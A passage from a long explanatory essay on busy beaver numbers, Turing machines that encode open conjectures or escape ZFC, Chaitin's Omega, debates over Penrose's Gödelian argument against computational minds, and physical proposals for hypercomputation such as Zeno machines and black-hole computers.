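The last thirteen machines took years of work. In 2003, Georgi Georgiev, a programmer known as Skelet, wrote a program that left 43 five-state machines unsettled. All thirteen were either among those 43 or machines he said he had solved by hand. Skelet #1 eventually loops, but only after more than 5 × 10⁵¹ steps, which would take about 10³⁵ years at a billion steps a second. The Coq proof for Skelet #17 is almost 7,000 lines long.

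Coq checked both the list of machines and the verdict on each, so nobody has to trust printouts like Brady's. A reader who trusts Coq needs to check only a 121-line file that states the result. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the proof into Lean, and the translation was complete by 25 July, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026), a monthly bulletin on busy beaver research.

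### Six states

The step from five states to six is enormous. The best six-state machine so far, which mxdys found in June 2025, halts after so many steps that describing the number takes three towers of 10s. The first tower is eight 10s high, meaning 10 to the power of 10 to the power of 10 and so on. Its value is the height of the second tower, and the second tower's value is the height of the third. BB(6) is larger than the value of the third. No computer could follow such a run step by step. People know that the machine halts because they found and applied rules that sum up huge numbers of steps at once.

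BusyBeaverWiki records 1,458,704 unsettled six-state machines in May 2023. Its *BB(6)* page shows 608 left as of 30 October 2026, counting machines with equivalent behaviour as one. Some of the recent progress is due to AI. BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2026) for August reports that mxdys used a language model to produce proofs for 20 machines that month, and that the list fell below 1,000. The list fell to 797 in September, and *TMBR* for that month calls the growing use of AI solvers a large factor.

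At least some of the rest will be much harder. The best known is Antihydra, which people picked out in June 2024. At certain moments its tape holds two blocks of 1s with a single 0 between them, and from then on the machine follows three rules:

- If the right block has an even length, 2b, its new length is 3b + 2, and the left block grows by two.
- If the right block has an odd length, 2b + 1, its new length is 3b + 3, and the left block shrinks by one.
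- If the right block has an odd length and the left block is empty, the machine halts.

The left block starts empty and the right block starts with four 1s. The right block's length goes 4, 8, 14, 23, 36, 56, while the left block's goes 0, 2, 4, 6, 5, 7. Antihydra therefore halts if and only if, at some point, the right block's length has been odd more than twice as often as it has been even.

This looks a lot like the Collatz loop, which also multiplies a number by about 3/2 or does something else, depending on whether the number is even or odd. The resemblance isn't really a coincidence, because a machine with very few states can sweep along a block, writing three symbols for every two it reads, and then act differently depending on whether a symbol is left over. Many small machines work in roughly this way, and mathematicians have no general method for such rules.

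If the lengths are even or odd at random, like fair coin flips, Antihydra's left block grows by half a symbol per round on average. On that assumption, Blanchard and colleagues put the chance that it ever halts at less than one in 10 to the power of 224 million. They say it "probviously" runs forever, using John Conway's blend of "probabilistic" and "obvious". Other six-state machines probviously halt, and for one the estimated chance of halting is 2 in 5. These are only estimates, and Blanchard and colleagues point out that a bad probabilistic model can give a 100% chance of halting to a machine that has been proved never to halt.

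Researchers call machines like Antihydra *Cryptids*. *At the Limits of Computability* (Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues, October 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that looks for them. The system runs an unsettled machine and compresses the tape into blocks. A Gemini model then guesses the rules, tests them against further runs and drafts a proof, which another part of the system translates into Lean. The system found and proved exact Collatz-like rules for eleven six-state machines that nobody had analysed before. These rules turn the question of whether each machine halts into a question about arithmetic, which may or may not be easier. They don't settle whether any of the eleven halts. Dos Santos and colleagues call the eleven Cryptids only provisionally, because other researchers reserve the name for machines whose arithmetic problem seems truly hard.

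Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of BB(6). They admit that this continues a long tradition of pessimism. Radó was pessimistic about four states and Brady about five, and both turned out to be wrong.

### Machines that test conjectures

Antihydra was found in a search, but people can also build machines around a problem they already care about. A 25-state Turing machine that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture has existed since 2016, and Google DeepMind reduced it to 21 states in October 2026, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *Cryptids*. Proving the value of BB(21) would therefore require settling Goldbach's conjecture.

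This works only for conjectures whose counterexamples we can confirm in finite time. If a number refutes the Collatz conjecture, the sequence starting from it might grow forever, and no finite run could confirm that. Charlie Reams's 14-state machine of October 2026 instead tests a weaker conjecture, that no sequence enters a cycle other than 4, 2, 1.

The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, implies a tight limit on how far the number of primes up to any point can differ from a simple estimate. The hypothesis is about an infinite set of points in the plane, but it is equivalent to a statement about whole numbers, which a machine could refute by searching if it is false. Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson described such a machine in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016). For n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, it adds up 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … as far as a limit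 that it gets by multiplying primes. It halts if the total ever differs from n²/2 by 6n√n or more, which happens if and only if the hypothesis is false.

That machine had 5,372 states. Yuri Matiyasevich and Stefan O'Rear reduced the number to 744 later in 2016. Joseph Shunia reduced it to 120 in September 2026, and Google DeepMind reduced it to 95 in October.

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*), and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof checkers. All of these machines therefore run forever, which no amount of running them could have shown.

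In 1965 James Randels outlined a machine with fewer than 400 states that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. Nobody knew whether it would halt until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in 1994.

### A machine that set theory can't settle

Almost all of mathematics follows from the standard axioms of set theory, known as ZFC. Suppose a machine goes through every possible proof from these axioms and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If ZFC is consistent, the machine runs forever. But a consistent theory of this kind can't prove its own consistency (Gödel's second incompleteness theorem), so ZFC can't prove that the machine runs forever. If ZFC proves only true statements, it can't prove that the machine halts either, because the machine doesn't halt.

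Yedidia and Aaronson built the first explicit machine whose behaviour ZFC can't settle, though by a less direct route. It had 7,910 states. Soon afterwards, Aaronson wrote in *Three announcements* that the best fate for a new result is that it "quickly becomes obsolete". O'Rear had a machine with 1,919 states within the month and one with 748 soon after. By August 2025 the record was 432. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, four people in turn reduced it to 215 over ten days in October 2026, two of them with help from ChatGPT. Claude helped write the formal proof for the 215-state machine.

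So ZFC can't prove the value of BB(215). If it could, ZFC could also prove that the 215-state machine is still running after BB(215) steps, and therefore never halts. The first busy beaver number that ZFC can't establish is therefore between BB(6) and BB(215). Aaronson has conjectured that it comes no later than BB(20).

The 95-state Riemann machine runs forever, and so does the 215-state machine if ZFC is consistent. Most mathematicians believed both facts before anyone had proved either. The first can be proved from ordinary axioms, while the second requires a further axiom, such as "ZFC is consistent". There is then another machine that this stronger theory can't settle. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that ZFC can't settle even with an added axiom about extremely large infinite sets.

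### Measuring programs in bits

A program's size can also be measured in bits rather than states. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million 0s has low complexity, because a short loop prints it. Most strings of a million random coin flips have a complexity of about a million bits, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. The exact value depends on the programming language, but switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them.

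No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, we could use it in a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first whose complexity is over N bits. However long the first program is, we could choose N large enough that the second program would be shorter than N bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print.

This way of measuring leads to a very compact description of which programs halt. In *From Philosophy to Program Size*, Gregory Chaitin begins with a number T whose Nth binary digit is 1 if the Nth program halts and 0 if it doesn't. T contains the answer to every halting question, but it uses far more digits than necessary. If we know that exactly 412 out of 1,000 programs halt, we can run all 1,000 side by side until 412 have stopped, and we then know that the rest never will. A count up to 1,000 takes only ten bits, so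 ten bits are enough to give us all 1,000 answers.

Chaitin's *halting probability*, Ω, does this for all programs at once. It needs a language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, so that we can flip a coin for each bit and know when the program is finished. A particular program of k bits then comes up with probability 1/2ᵏ. Ω is the probability that a program chosen this way halts, which is the sum of these probabilities over all programs that halt.

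Suppose we know the first n binary digits of Ω. We run all programs, a few steps at a time, and add 1/2ᵏ to a total whenever a program of k bits halts. The total rises towards Ω, so it eventually reaches the number given by those n digits. At that point it is less than 1/2ⁿ short of Ω. If any program of up to n bits halted later, it would add at least 1/2ⁿ and push the total above Ω, which is impossible. So every program of up to n bits that has not halted by then will run forever.

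For example, if Ω began 0.101 in binary, it would lie between 5/8 and 6/8. Once the total reached 5/8, a three-bit program still running could never halt, because halting would add 1/8 and bring the total to at least 6/8.

Enough digits of Ω would therefore have settled Fermat's Last Theorem, and would settle the Riemann hypothesis and Goldbach's conjecture. In practice they would be useless, because the time the total takes to reach the first n digits grows faster than any computable function of n. The digits are also incompressible, apart from a fixed amount. A program that produced the first n could be extended by a fixed amount to work out what every halting program of up to n bits prints, and then print something else. The extended program must be longer than n bits, so the original must be almost n bits long. Chaitin proved that if a theory is sound and a program can check its proofs,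 the theory can establish only finitely many digits of Ω.

### Could the record reveal a limit?

People using computers have now worked out whether each Turing machine with up to five states halts, and have done the same for all but a few hundred of those with six. Turing expected that anyone who kept going through such a list would need essentially new methods, and they did. Detecting simple loops was enough for most of the five-state machines, and a few general techniques handled nearly all the others, but the last thirteen each needed a separate proof.

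The successes so far can't establish that humans could find every busy beaver number in this way, as some people argue. No program can find them all, but a program could simply store the five known values. It could also find them. The proof of BB(5) is a text that Coq accepts, so a program that gave Coq every possible text in order would eventually reach it. The same program with Lean would reach the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. This would take absurdly long, so people and their AI systems are clearly far better at *searching* for proofs. But a single fixed program with unlimited time could produce every result on record, and this would still be true if someone proved the value of BB(6).

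The failures don't prove that people have a limit either. The number of open six-state machines fell by almost 40% in September and October 2026, and the Riemann machine, which had looked hopeless for years, is now settled. Even the 215-state machine only shows a limit of one set of axioms, and people can add more. To prove that people have a limit, we would have to show that some program could list every halting fact they will ever correctly establish, including those they get from axioms nobody has thought of yet. If such a program exists, people will never be able to work out some busy beaver numbers.

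## Does Penrose's argument show that human minds escape the limit?

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argues that no program could list every halting fact that people can establish. For any program that tests halting, the diagonal argument produces a case that the program gets wrong or doesn't answer. Penrose pointed out that people who follow the argument know the right answer in that case, so they seem to do something the program can't. He published the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and defended it at much greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

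### The argument

Take any partial halting tester P that simply keeps running when it has no answer, and write:

```
D(p):
    run P(p, p) and wait for its answer
    if the answer is "halts": loop forever
    if the answer is "runs forever": stop
```

When D runs on its own text, it would do the opposite of whatever P answered. P is never wrong, so it never answers, and D waits for ever. We have therefore proved that D never halts, even though P never gives that answer.

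P's silence matters because nobody can confirm by watching that D will wait for ever. If P returned "unknown" instead, we could make D stop at that point, and any machine could run D to confirm that it stops.

Penrose's reasoning has three steps:

1. For every partial halting tester P, we can construct a program D on which P gives no answer.
2. We can see that this D never halts.
3. So whichever P someone proposes as a model of our ability to judge programs, we can do better than P, and the model is wrong.

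The first step is a theorem. The third follows from the second if "we can see" describes the same task that P was given. Nearly all the dispute is about the second step. Penrose thinks the argument succeeds, and that mathematical understanding must therefore depend on a physical process that no computer can simulate.

### Gödel's disjunction and Lucas

Gödel had concluded more cautiously in a 1951 lecture that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or some problems about whole-number equations are "absolutely unsolvable", meaning that no proof people could ever think of would settle them. *Penrose's Gödelian argument*, a review of Penrose's second book by the logician Solomon Feferman, quotes this conclusion.

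The same reasoning applies to halting. Suppose that some program lists every statement of the form "this program runs forever" that people could ever prove, and that all these statements are true. We can turn the list into a partial halting tester, which answers "runs forever" when the statement turns up. The D built from this tester runs forever, but that fact never turns up on the list, so nobody could ever prove it. Therefore either no program produces the list, or people can never answer some halting question, or both. Gödel was inclined to believe the first, but he claimed to have proved only that at least one is true.

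*Minds, Machines and Gödel*, a 1961 paper by the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas, begins with the claim that Gödel's theorem "seems to me to prove that Mechanism is false". Lucas imagined a contest in which someone proposes a machine as a model of the mind, and he finds a sentence that the machine can't prove but that he can see is true. Adding that sentence to the machine's axioms produces a different machine, for which Lucas finds a new sentence. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, he later described this as a schema for refuting any particular machine, rather than a single conclusive proof.

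The argument still has defenders. In October 2025, Against Professional Philosophy's *Mind, Mechanism, and Materialism* called the argument from Gödel's theorem the most mathematically rigorous case against computational theories of the mind.

### How do we know that the tester is right?

The proof that D never halts uses the fact that P is right whenever it answers. Penrose gives us this fact along with P, but P's only input is the text of D.

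The philosopher Nick Huggett makes this objection in *A short note on the significance of the Penrose-halting theorem* (*The Bulletin of Symbolic Logic*, December 2025). He argues that a fair comparison would give both sides the same task of saying, from a program's text alone, whether the program halts when it runs on that text. A person looking at D can easily see that it is built around some tester, but she can't conclude that D never halts until she has worked out that the tester is sound.

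It can be very hard to know that a tester is sound. Suppose a tester ignores its input program and searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture, and outputs "runs forever" if it finds one. If the conjecture is true, the tester never gives an answer, so it is never wrong. If the conjecture is false, it eventually gives the same answer about every program, and is often wrong. The D built from this tester halts if and only if the conjecture is false. Anyone told that the tester is sound has therefore been told that the conjecture is true, and can easily deduce that D never halts.

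Huggett proves that no program can recognise soundness in general. Suppose that a program S decides whether any given tester is sound. Then we could write this tester:

```
X(m):
    if m is not built like D around some tester: loop forever
    take out the tester and give it to S
    if S answers "sound": answer "runs forever"
    else: loop forever
```

X applies Penrose's insight mechanically. X is sound because it answers only when m is built around a sound tester, and such an m does run forever on its own text. If we build a D around X and give it to X, then X detects the construction, S confirms that X is sound, and X answers "runs forever". But we have already proved that a sound tester never answers about the D built around it, so S can't exist.

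The same proof shows that no program can even semi-decide soundness, which means eventually outputting yes for every sound tester and never for an unsound one. If people could do this for every tester, they could do something no machine can, but that is what Penrose is trying to prove. Huggett therefore calls the argument question-begging.

Penrose noticed that a program can construct D from P, which suggests that a machine can also improve on P, but he wondered whether such a machine would know that D never halts. A ten-line program could take the text of any tester and print the text of its D, followed by the words "never halts". It would be right whenever the tester was sound, and a person who relies on the same assumption does no better. Whether the program *knows* anything is a question about consciousness, but the answer wouldn't change what it can compute.

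### Could we be machines without knowing which?

Another version of the argument, which Huggett credits to a correspondent, Molyneux, doesn't require us to be given a tester. It supposes that Alice is a machine whose whole method of judging halting is a partial tester P, and that she knows both that her method is P and that P is sound. She can then apply the theorem and conclude that the D built around P never halts. But the theorem also shows that P never reaches this conclusion. Since Alice's method is P, this is a contradiction, and it seems to follow that she can't be such a machine.

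However, the contradiction shows only that our assumptions about Alice can't all be true, and she may well be a machine that doesn't know she is sound. In Huggett's example, P contains a routine that looks for programs built like D, tries to prove that the tester inside is sound, and answers "runs forever" if it succeeds. P can use this routine on other testers without ever making a mistake. When P is given its own D, the routine has to prove that P is sound, and the theorem guarantees that it never will.

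In 1967, the philosopher Paul Benacerraf reached much the same conclusion about Lucas's argument. He held that it proves at most that either no formal system has all of our arithmetical ability, or we can't understand the one that does well enough to construct its unprovable sentence. In the second case, we could be machines but unable to find out which machines we are. Lucas replied that nobody has to find the sentence alone, because other mathematicians and computers could help.

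This seems to answer only the easier part of the problem. Even if P had a trillion lines, a computer could quickly write down the corresponding D. But to know that D never halts, we would have to know that those trillion lines never produce a wrong answer.

Penrose's conclusion in *Shadows of the Mind* allows for this, since he says only that mathematicians do not use "a knowably sound algorithm". He then gives two reasons to reject the possibility. He finds it hard to believe that natural selection gave us an unknowable algorithm for advanced mathematics. He also imagines engineers who train robots to do mathematics as well as we do. Because the engineers would know the training rules, he argues, the robots' algorithm would be knowable and his argument would apply to it. But people can know how a system was made without knowing that it is sound. Companies have all the code that trained their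 language models and every number inside them, and still can't use these to prove that a model's next answer is true.

Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, found a second argument in the same book, which he thought more novel and much more interesting. In this argument, Alice only *supposes* that her method is P, without having to discover her algorithm or check it. She is certain that her own reasoning is sound, so on this supposition P is sound and D never halts. She reached this conclusion by her own reasoning, so if her method is P, then P could reach it too, but we know that it can't. She therefore rejects the supposition, whatever P is.

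Chalmers blamed the contradiction on Alice's certainty that she is sound. Alice can consider the sentence "Alice will never be certain of this sentence". If she were ever certain of it, it would be false. But she is certain that everything she is certain of is true, so she concludes that she will never be certain of the sentence. That is what the sentence says, so now she is certain of it, and it is false. This reasoning doesn't use algorithms, so it applies whether or not Alice is a machine. If certainty about one's own soundness leads to contradictions by itself, the contradiction in Penrose's second argument is no evidence that she isn't a machine.

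In 1962, C. H. Whiteley challenged Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this formula". Everyone else can assert it consistently, but it would be odd to conclude that they have mathematical powers Lucas lacked.

A formal version of Penrose's second argument must use concepts of truth and provability that can apply to statements about truth and provability, which can lead to paradoxes. In *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II*, Koellner (2018) set out a system called DTK that has both concepts and showed that Gödel's disjunction is provable in it.

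### Do mathematicians have to be infallible?

All these arguments compare machines with an idealised mathematician who never gets anything wrong, or at least never contradicts herself. Feferman's review explains that Penrose needs only the weaker assumption, consistency. A consistent theory that contains ordinary arithmetic is right whenever it proves that a program never halts. If the program did halt, the theory could also prove that it halts, by writing out the run step by step, and would contradict itself. Feferman adds that Penrose moves between consistency, the more demanding ω-consistency, and the truth of everything a theory proves about numbers.

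One of the mistakes that Feferman found shows why the difference matters. Penrose wrote that any consistent theory stays consistent if we add its Gödel sentence, which it can't prove and which amounts to "this theory is consistent". Let PA be the standard axioms for whole numbers, and let F be PA plus the false axiom "PA is inconsistent". F is consistent, because PA can't prove its own consistency and so can't refute the new axiom. But adding "F is consistent" to F makes it inconsistent, even though the added statement is true. F contains everything in PA, so if F is consistent, PA is too, which contradicts the false axiom.

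F implies that a search for a contradiction in PA will eventually halt. The search never halts, but this false claim doesn't lead to a contradiction within F. A reasoner can therefore be consistent, and right about every program it says never halts, but still be wrong about some programs it says halt.

Feferman didn't think these corrections were enough to defeat Penrose. He found a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, but thought Penrose's argument did nothing to support that view. One of his objections was that we can be confident a theory is consistent without the grasp of mathematical truth that Penrose relies on. For example, logicians can sometimes show that a strong theory is consistent if a weaker and more trustworthy one is. He also stressed that mathematicians find proofs by insight and inspiration, not by searching through all possible texts. That is true, but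 a program might reach the same results in a different way.

Turing had answered this type of argument before Lucas or Penrose made it. In a 1947 lecture, he said that "if a machine is expected to be infallible, it cannot also be intelligent". The theorem about D only limits testers that never make mistakes. A machine that sometimes makes mistakes can wrongly answer "runs forever" about its own D. In 1950, Turing added that people often give wrong answers too, and that outwitting one machine isn't the same as outwitting all of them at once.

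A machine that can correct itself can eventually give the right answer about whether any program halts. It first answers "runs forever", then runs the program and changes its answer to "halts" if the program stops. It changes its answer at most once. It is no use as a decider, because it gives us no way to tell whether "runs forever" is final. But if mathematicians may also revise their answers, we should compare them with this sort of machine.

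Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but called our inconsistencies "mistakes rather than set policies". We drop one of the two claims when we notice that they conflict. He also pointed out that in ordinary logic everything follows from a contradiction, whereas people don't believe just anything. But in some logics, not everything follows from a contradiction, and a contradiction can stay hidden for a long time. Gottlob Frege worked for many years on axioms meant to put arithmetic on a secure basis, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them.

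Penrose likewise replied that mathematicians can correct their errors, and that the relevant results are those they accept as beyond doubt after careful checking. This describes mathematics well, but his argument also requires a body of results with no errors at all, and requires us to know that there are none.

### Does progress on busy beavers show that people compute the uncomputable?

Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher and computer scientist, has tried to argue from a track record instead of from a single program, as Penrose did. *A new Gödelian argument for hypercomputing minds based on the busy beaver problem* (2006), which he wrote with seven co-authors, sets out the argument. To *hypercompute* is to compute something no Turing machine can. The paper uses Radó's original busy beaver function Σ(n), the largest number of 1s that a halting n-state machine leaves on its tape. Like BB(n),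 Σ(n) is uncomputable.

The argument's main premise is that if people can compute Σ(n), they can eventually compute Σ(n + 1). People have computed Σ(1), so by the premise they can get Σ(2), then Σ(3), and so on without end, which no Turing machine can do. The abstract describes the argument as "formidable, not conclusive".

The argument is valid, so its conclusion depends on whether the premise is true. If a person's reasoning is some fixed program that proves only true things, there is an n at which it gets stuck, and the premise is false. Someone who thinks the mind is computable therefore has no reason to grant the premise. The evidence for it is that people have worked out the first five values, but a mind that will get stuck at the seventh value, or the thousandth, would have the same record so far.

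In *Hypercomputing Minds*, Hertel (2020) offered as evidence his work on 1,676,482 five-state machines that standard methods had left undecided. He proved that 1,468,620 of them never halt, and called this a tiny step towards confirming the argument. But he did it by recording how the tapes changed, looking for patterns, and proving automatically that the patterns continue for ever, all of which an ordinary computer can do. Language models, which also run on ordinary computers, helped to settle six-state machines in 2026. Settling new machines is therefore not a sign of hypercomputation, because ordinary computers can do it and by definition they cannot hypercompute.

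Bringsjord's group began from Gödel's objection to Turing's assumption that a mind has only finitely many distinguishable states. Gödel accepted that the number is finite at any one time, but saw no reason why it could not grow towards infinity as the mind develops. This is a fair criticism of Turing's argument, but growth isn't enough to escape the limit. The number of configurations a Turing machine can be in also grows as it fills more of its tape. To escape the limit, the mind would have to grow in a way that no program could imitate.

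Bringsjord and Konstantine Arkoudas had published a different argument two years earlier, in *The modal argument for hypercomputing minds* (2004). A reviewer reduced it to three statements. First, no Turing machine can solve the halting problem. Second, we can imagine a person who carries out infinitely many steps in a finite time, so it is logically possible for a person to solve it. Third, people can therefore compute more than Turing machines. The reviewer added that a person might not find this convincing. We can just as easily imagine a laptop that does the same, and we wouldn't conclude that laptops can solve the halting problem.

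### What people can prove about a system they trust

A recent theorem makes explicit the assumption that causes trouble in Penrose's argument. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider an AI system that can answer a question or say "don't know". They call it *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer, and *trusted* if some group of people assumes it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a human has a provably correct solution. They prove that no system can have all three properties.

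Suppose that a system A judges whether programs halt on every input. The proof uses a program G, which receives another program q together with T, which is supposed to be a complete record of A's work when it judged q:

```
G(q, T):
    if T is not a genuine record of A judging q: stop
    if T ends with "q halts on every input":
        run q on (q, T)
        output "Not" followed by the result
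    else: stop
```

If A is accurate, G halts on every input, because it runs q only after A has correctly said that q always halts. But an accurate A can never say that G always halts. Suppose it did, and let R be the record. Given its own text and R, G would run itself on that same input and output the result with "Not" in front. Its output would then be the same as its own output with an extra word, which is impossible. The same contradiction prevents a language in which every program halts from containing its own interpreter.

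People who assume that A is accurate can therefore prove in a few lines that G always halts, but A can never output that answer. The same is true if A makes random choices, and for questions other than halting. For example, for any number of steps T, some program provably won't stop within T steps, but an accurate system needs almost T steps to output that answer. If T is a trillion, a person who assumes the system is accurate can get the answer from a short proof, while the system must run for nearly a trillion steps or output "don't know".

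This is a correct version of what Penrose noticed, but it doesn't place people above machines, because it depends on the assumption that A can be trusted. If A ever approved a program q that loops when given its own text and A's record, G would loop too. So "G always halts" is true only if A never makes that mistake. People who trust A assume it never does, and they may have no proof. Panigrahy and Sharan allow trust to come from experience alone, and they point out that it can be misplaced.

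We could also give the same assumption to another program, B. B could prove that G always halts as easily as we can, but there would be a new G that B couldn't judge. If we gave the assumption to A, and A inferred that G always halts, A would no longer be accurate. People avoid this only because the system they trust is not themselves. If a program could check records of Alice's reasoning, we could build a G for Alice, and a machine given the assumption that she is accurate could prove something that she could never correctly assert. Penrose would deny that any program could check such records, but we would need another argument to show that he is right.

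Panigrahy and Sharan distance their result from those of Lucas and Penrose, and write that they aren't arguing that human reasoning is strictly superior. They also accept that an accurate and trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems.

They extended the result to systems that are allowed to be wrong sometimes. Such a system may answer differently each time we ask. They call it *calibrated* if, whenever it answers "halts" with a nonzero probability p, the program's real chance of halting is within 0.25 of p. The program can make random choices, so its chance of halting may be anything from 0 to 1. They then describe a program that repeatedly asks the system whether the program itself will halt, until it can tell if the system answers "halts" more or less than half the time. The program loops forever if it is more than half, and stops if it is less.

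Suppose the system answers "halts" 80% of the time. The program almost certainly detects this and loops, so its chance of halting is at most 1%. If the system answers "halts" 20% of the time, the program's chance of halting is at least 99%. At exactly 50%, the program usually never reaches a decision, so its chance of halting is at most 10%. In each case, the rate at which the system answers "halts" differs from the program's chance of halting by more than 0.25, so a calibrated system can never answer "halts". The program then halts with probability at least 99%, and anyone who trusts that the system is calibrated can prove this.

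Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that the system always replies "don't know". This doesn't quite follow from their definition, because the system could answer "doesn't halt" up to about a quarter of the time and still count as calibrated. But the main point is right, and again it applies to people as well as machines. A program that kept asking a person whether it would halt, and then did the opposite of her usual answer, would cause her the same difficulty.

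### If human reasoning is computable, and if it isn't

Suppose that some program could list everything people will ever be able to prove about halting, and that we are never wrong when we prove that a program runs forever. Then there is a program D, built around the first, that runs forever although nobody will ever prove it. We could never prove that the program behind our own reasoning is sound. We might still find good evidence, perhaps from studying brains, that a certain program P describes how we reason and hardly ever goes wrong. It would then be sensible to bet that the D built around P never halts, and we would probably be right, but we wouldn't have a proof. Under these assumptions, computers could in principle do all the mathematics that people can.

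Even if no program could produce the list, it wouldn't follow that people can solve the halting problem. An endless series of coin flips is almost certainly one that no program could print, but it wouldn't help anyone decide which programs halt. We would still have to show that whatever is uncomputable in our thinking lets us decide correctly, for every program, whether it halts, and none of the arguments from Gödel's theorem contains any attempt to show this.

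Rapaport (2022) points out in *Will AI Succeed?* that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is uncomputable, and that no such argument has won the general acceptance that Turing's has. A striking example of human insight can't prove this, because for any halting question that people answer correctly, some program gives the same answer. The belief that minds go beyond computation is still common, and *Is Every Cognitive Phenomenon Computable?* (2026) describes a deep conviction among cognitive scientists that computability can't account for consciousness or agency.

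## Could physics or chance supply answers that no program can?

If Penrose is right, some process in the brain does what no program can. The diagonal argument doesn't rule this out. It works only if the halting tester is itself a program, because the contrary program D uses the tester as a component. Suppose the tester is instead a crystal that glows whenever someone asks it about a program that halts. A machine that consults the crystal and then does the opposite isn't an ordinary program, so the crystal can be right about every ordinary program without being right about that machine. Computer scientists call an imagined device like the crystal a *halting oracle*.

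If an oracle could tell whether any ordinary program halts, the same argument would apply to machines that use the oracle. None of them could tell, for every such machine, whether it halts. *Zeno machines and hypercomputation* (Potgieter, 2011) stresses the suggestion that every reasonable model of computation has its own halting problem. An oracle for ordinary programs would still be remarkable, and whether one can exist is a question about physics.

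### The physical Church–Turing thesis

The Church–Turing thesis says that a Turing machine can compute anything a person can work out by following rules. The *physical Church–Turing thesis* is the stronger claim that no physical process can compute more than a Turing machine can. Turing defended the original thesis by considering how much a person with pencil and paper can take in at a glance, so his argument does not extend to physical systems such as black holes.

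Copeland and Shagrir, in *Physical Computability Theses*, distinguish several versions of the physical thesis. A modest version covers only systems that compute, while a bolder one holds that a Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any desired accuracy. They conclude that nobody yet knows whether any version is true.

Whether physics or chance could supply such answers depends on what we count as computing. Suppose we watch a radioactive sample for ever, writing 1 for each second in which an atom decays and 0 for every other second. If decay is truly random, almost certainly no program could print this record. But we can't use the sample to answer a question of our choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* therefore requires that the users of a physical computer be able to choose the question, read the answer and repeat the run,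 and that a rule fix in advance which answer is right. Someone must also be able to build the machine, and it must not break down before it finishes.

Physics also contains undecidable questions, but they don't give us a way to solve the halting problem. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Perez-Garcia and Michael Wolf proved that no program can determine for every idealised sheet of atoms, from a description of how the atoms interact, whether there is a gap between the sheet's lowest energy and the next. Their proof encodes a program in the interactions, so that whether the sheet has a gap depends on whether the program halts. Measuring a real sample wouldn't settle whether the program halts, because any real sample is finite. A sheet may show no gap until it reaches some enormous size, and no program can compute that size in general. A small sample without a gap therefore doesn't show that a larger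 one would have none, just as a program that has run for a year may still halt later.

### Infinitely many steps in a finite time

Perhaps the simplest design for an oracle is a Turing machine that keeps accelerating. Its first step takes half a second, the next a quarter, the next an eighth, and after one second it has completed infinitely many steps. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) calls this a Zeno machine. To find out whether a program halts, the machine simulates it and switches on a lamp if the program halts. If the lamp is still dark after one second, the program runs forever.

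By the 62nd step, light wouldn't have time to cross an atom, so no signal could pass between the machine's parts unless they were smaller than that. In 2001 E. B. Davies described a machine that builds a smaller, faster copy of itself, which builds another, and so on. This seems consistent with Newton's mechanics. But as Davies pointed out, real matter consists of atoms and obeys quantum mechanics, so the copies would soon become too small for anyone to build.

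### Computers outside black holes

In relativity, two travellers who part and meet again may have aged by different amounts. Itamar Pitowsky used this in a 1987 lecture, when Fermat's Last Theorem was still unproved. He imagined a mathematician who goes into orbit while his students, then their students, and so on, check the theorem case by case. With extreme enough acceleration, the endless search would fit into a finite part of the mathematician's life.

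General relativity also allows *Malament–Hogarth spacetimes*, in which one traveller can, after a finite time, see all of another's endless history. The equations for an eternal rotating black hole describe one. In 2001 Gábor Etesi and István Németi explored the idea in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*. A computer stays outside the black hole, simulates a program and sends a flash of light if the program stops. An observer writes down "runs forever" and falls in. Any flash the computer ever sends will reach her before she crosses the inner horizon, a surface deep inside the black hole, although only a finite time passes on her watch. If she sees a flash, she changes her answer to "halts", but she can't send the answer back out to anyone.

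There are many practical objections. A suitable black hole is probably out of reach, and the computer may need unlimited memory and therefore unlimited matter. A machine that runs for ever will also malfunction at some point with probability 1. John Earman and John Norton added that light gains energy as it falls in, so the flash might destroy the observer. Németi and others have proposed answers to several of these objections, such as a population of computers that check and repair one another.

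Borsten and Kim (2026), in *Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity*, make the more basic objection that the scheme relies on relativity and leaves out quantum theory. In quantum theory, black holes slowly evaporate. A black hole can last for ever only if something keeps feeding it heat, and the computer has to sit in that heat. At any given moment the computer is very unlikely to meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it, but over an endless time it is certain to meet one, so the computation is finite.

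They find similar limits elsewhere. In ordinary flat spacetime, an observer can gain time on a computer by accelerating, but acceleration makes empty space feel hot to her. If she can survive temperatures up to T, and a time τ passes on her own clock, the factor α by which she speeds up the computer satisfies

ln α ≤ πTτ

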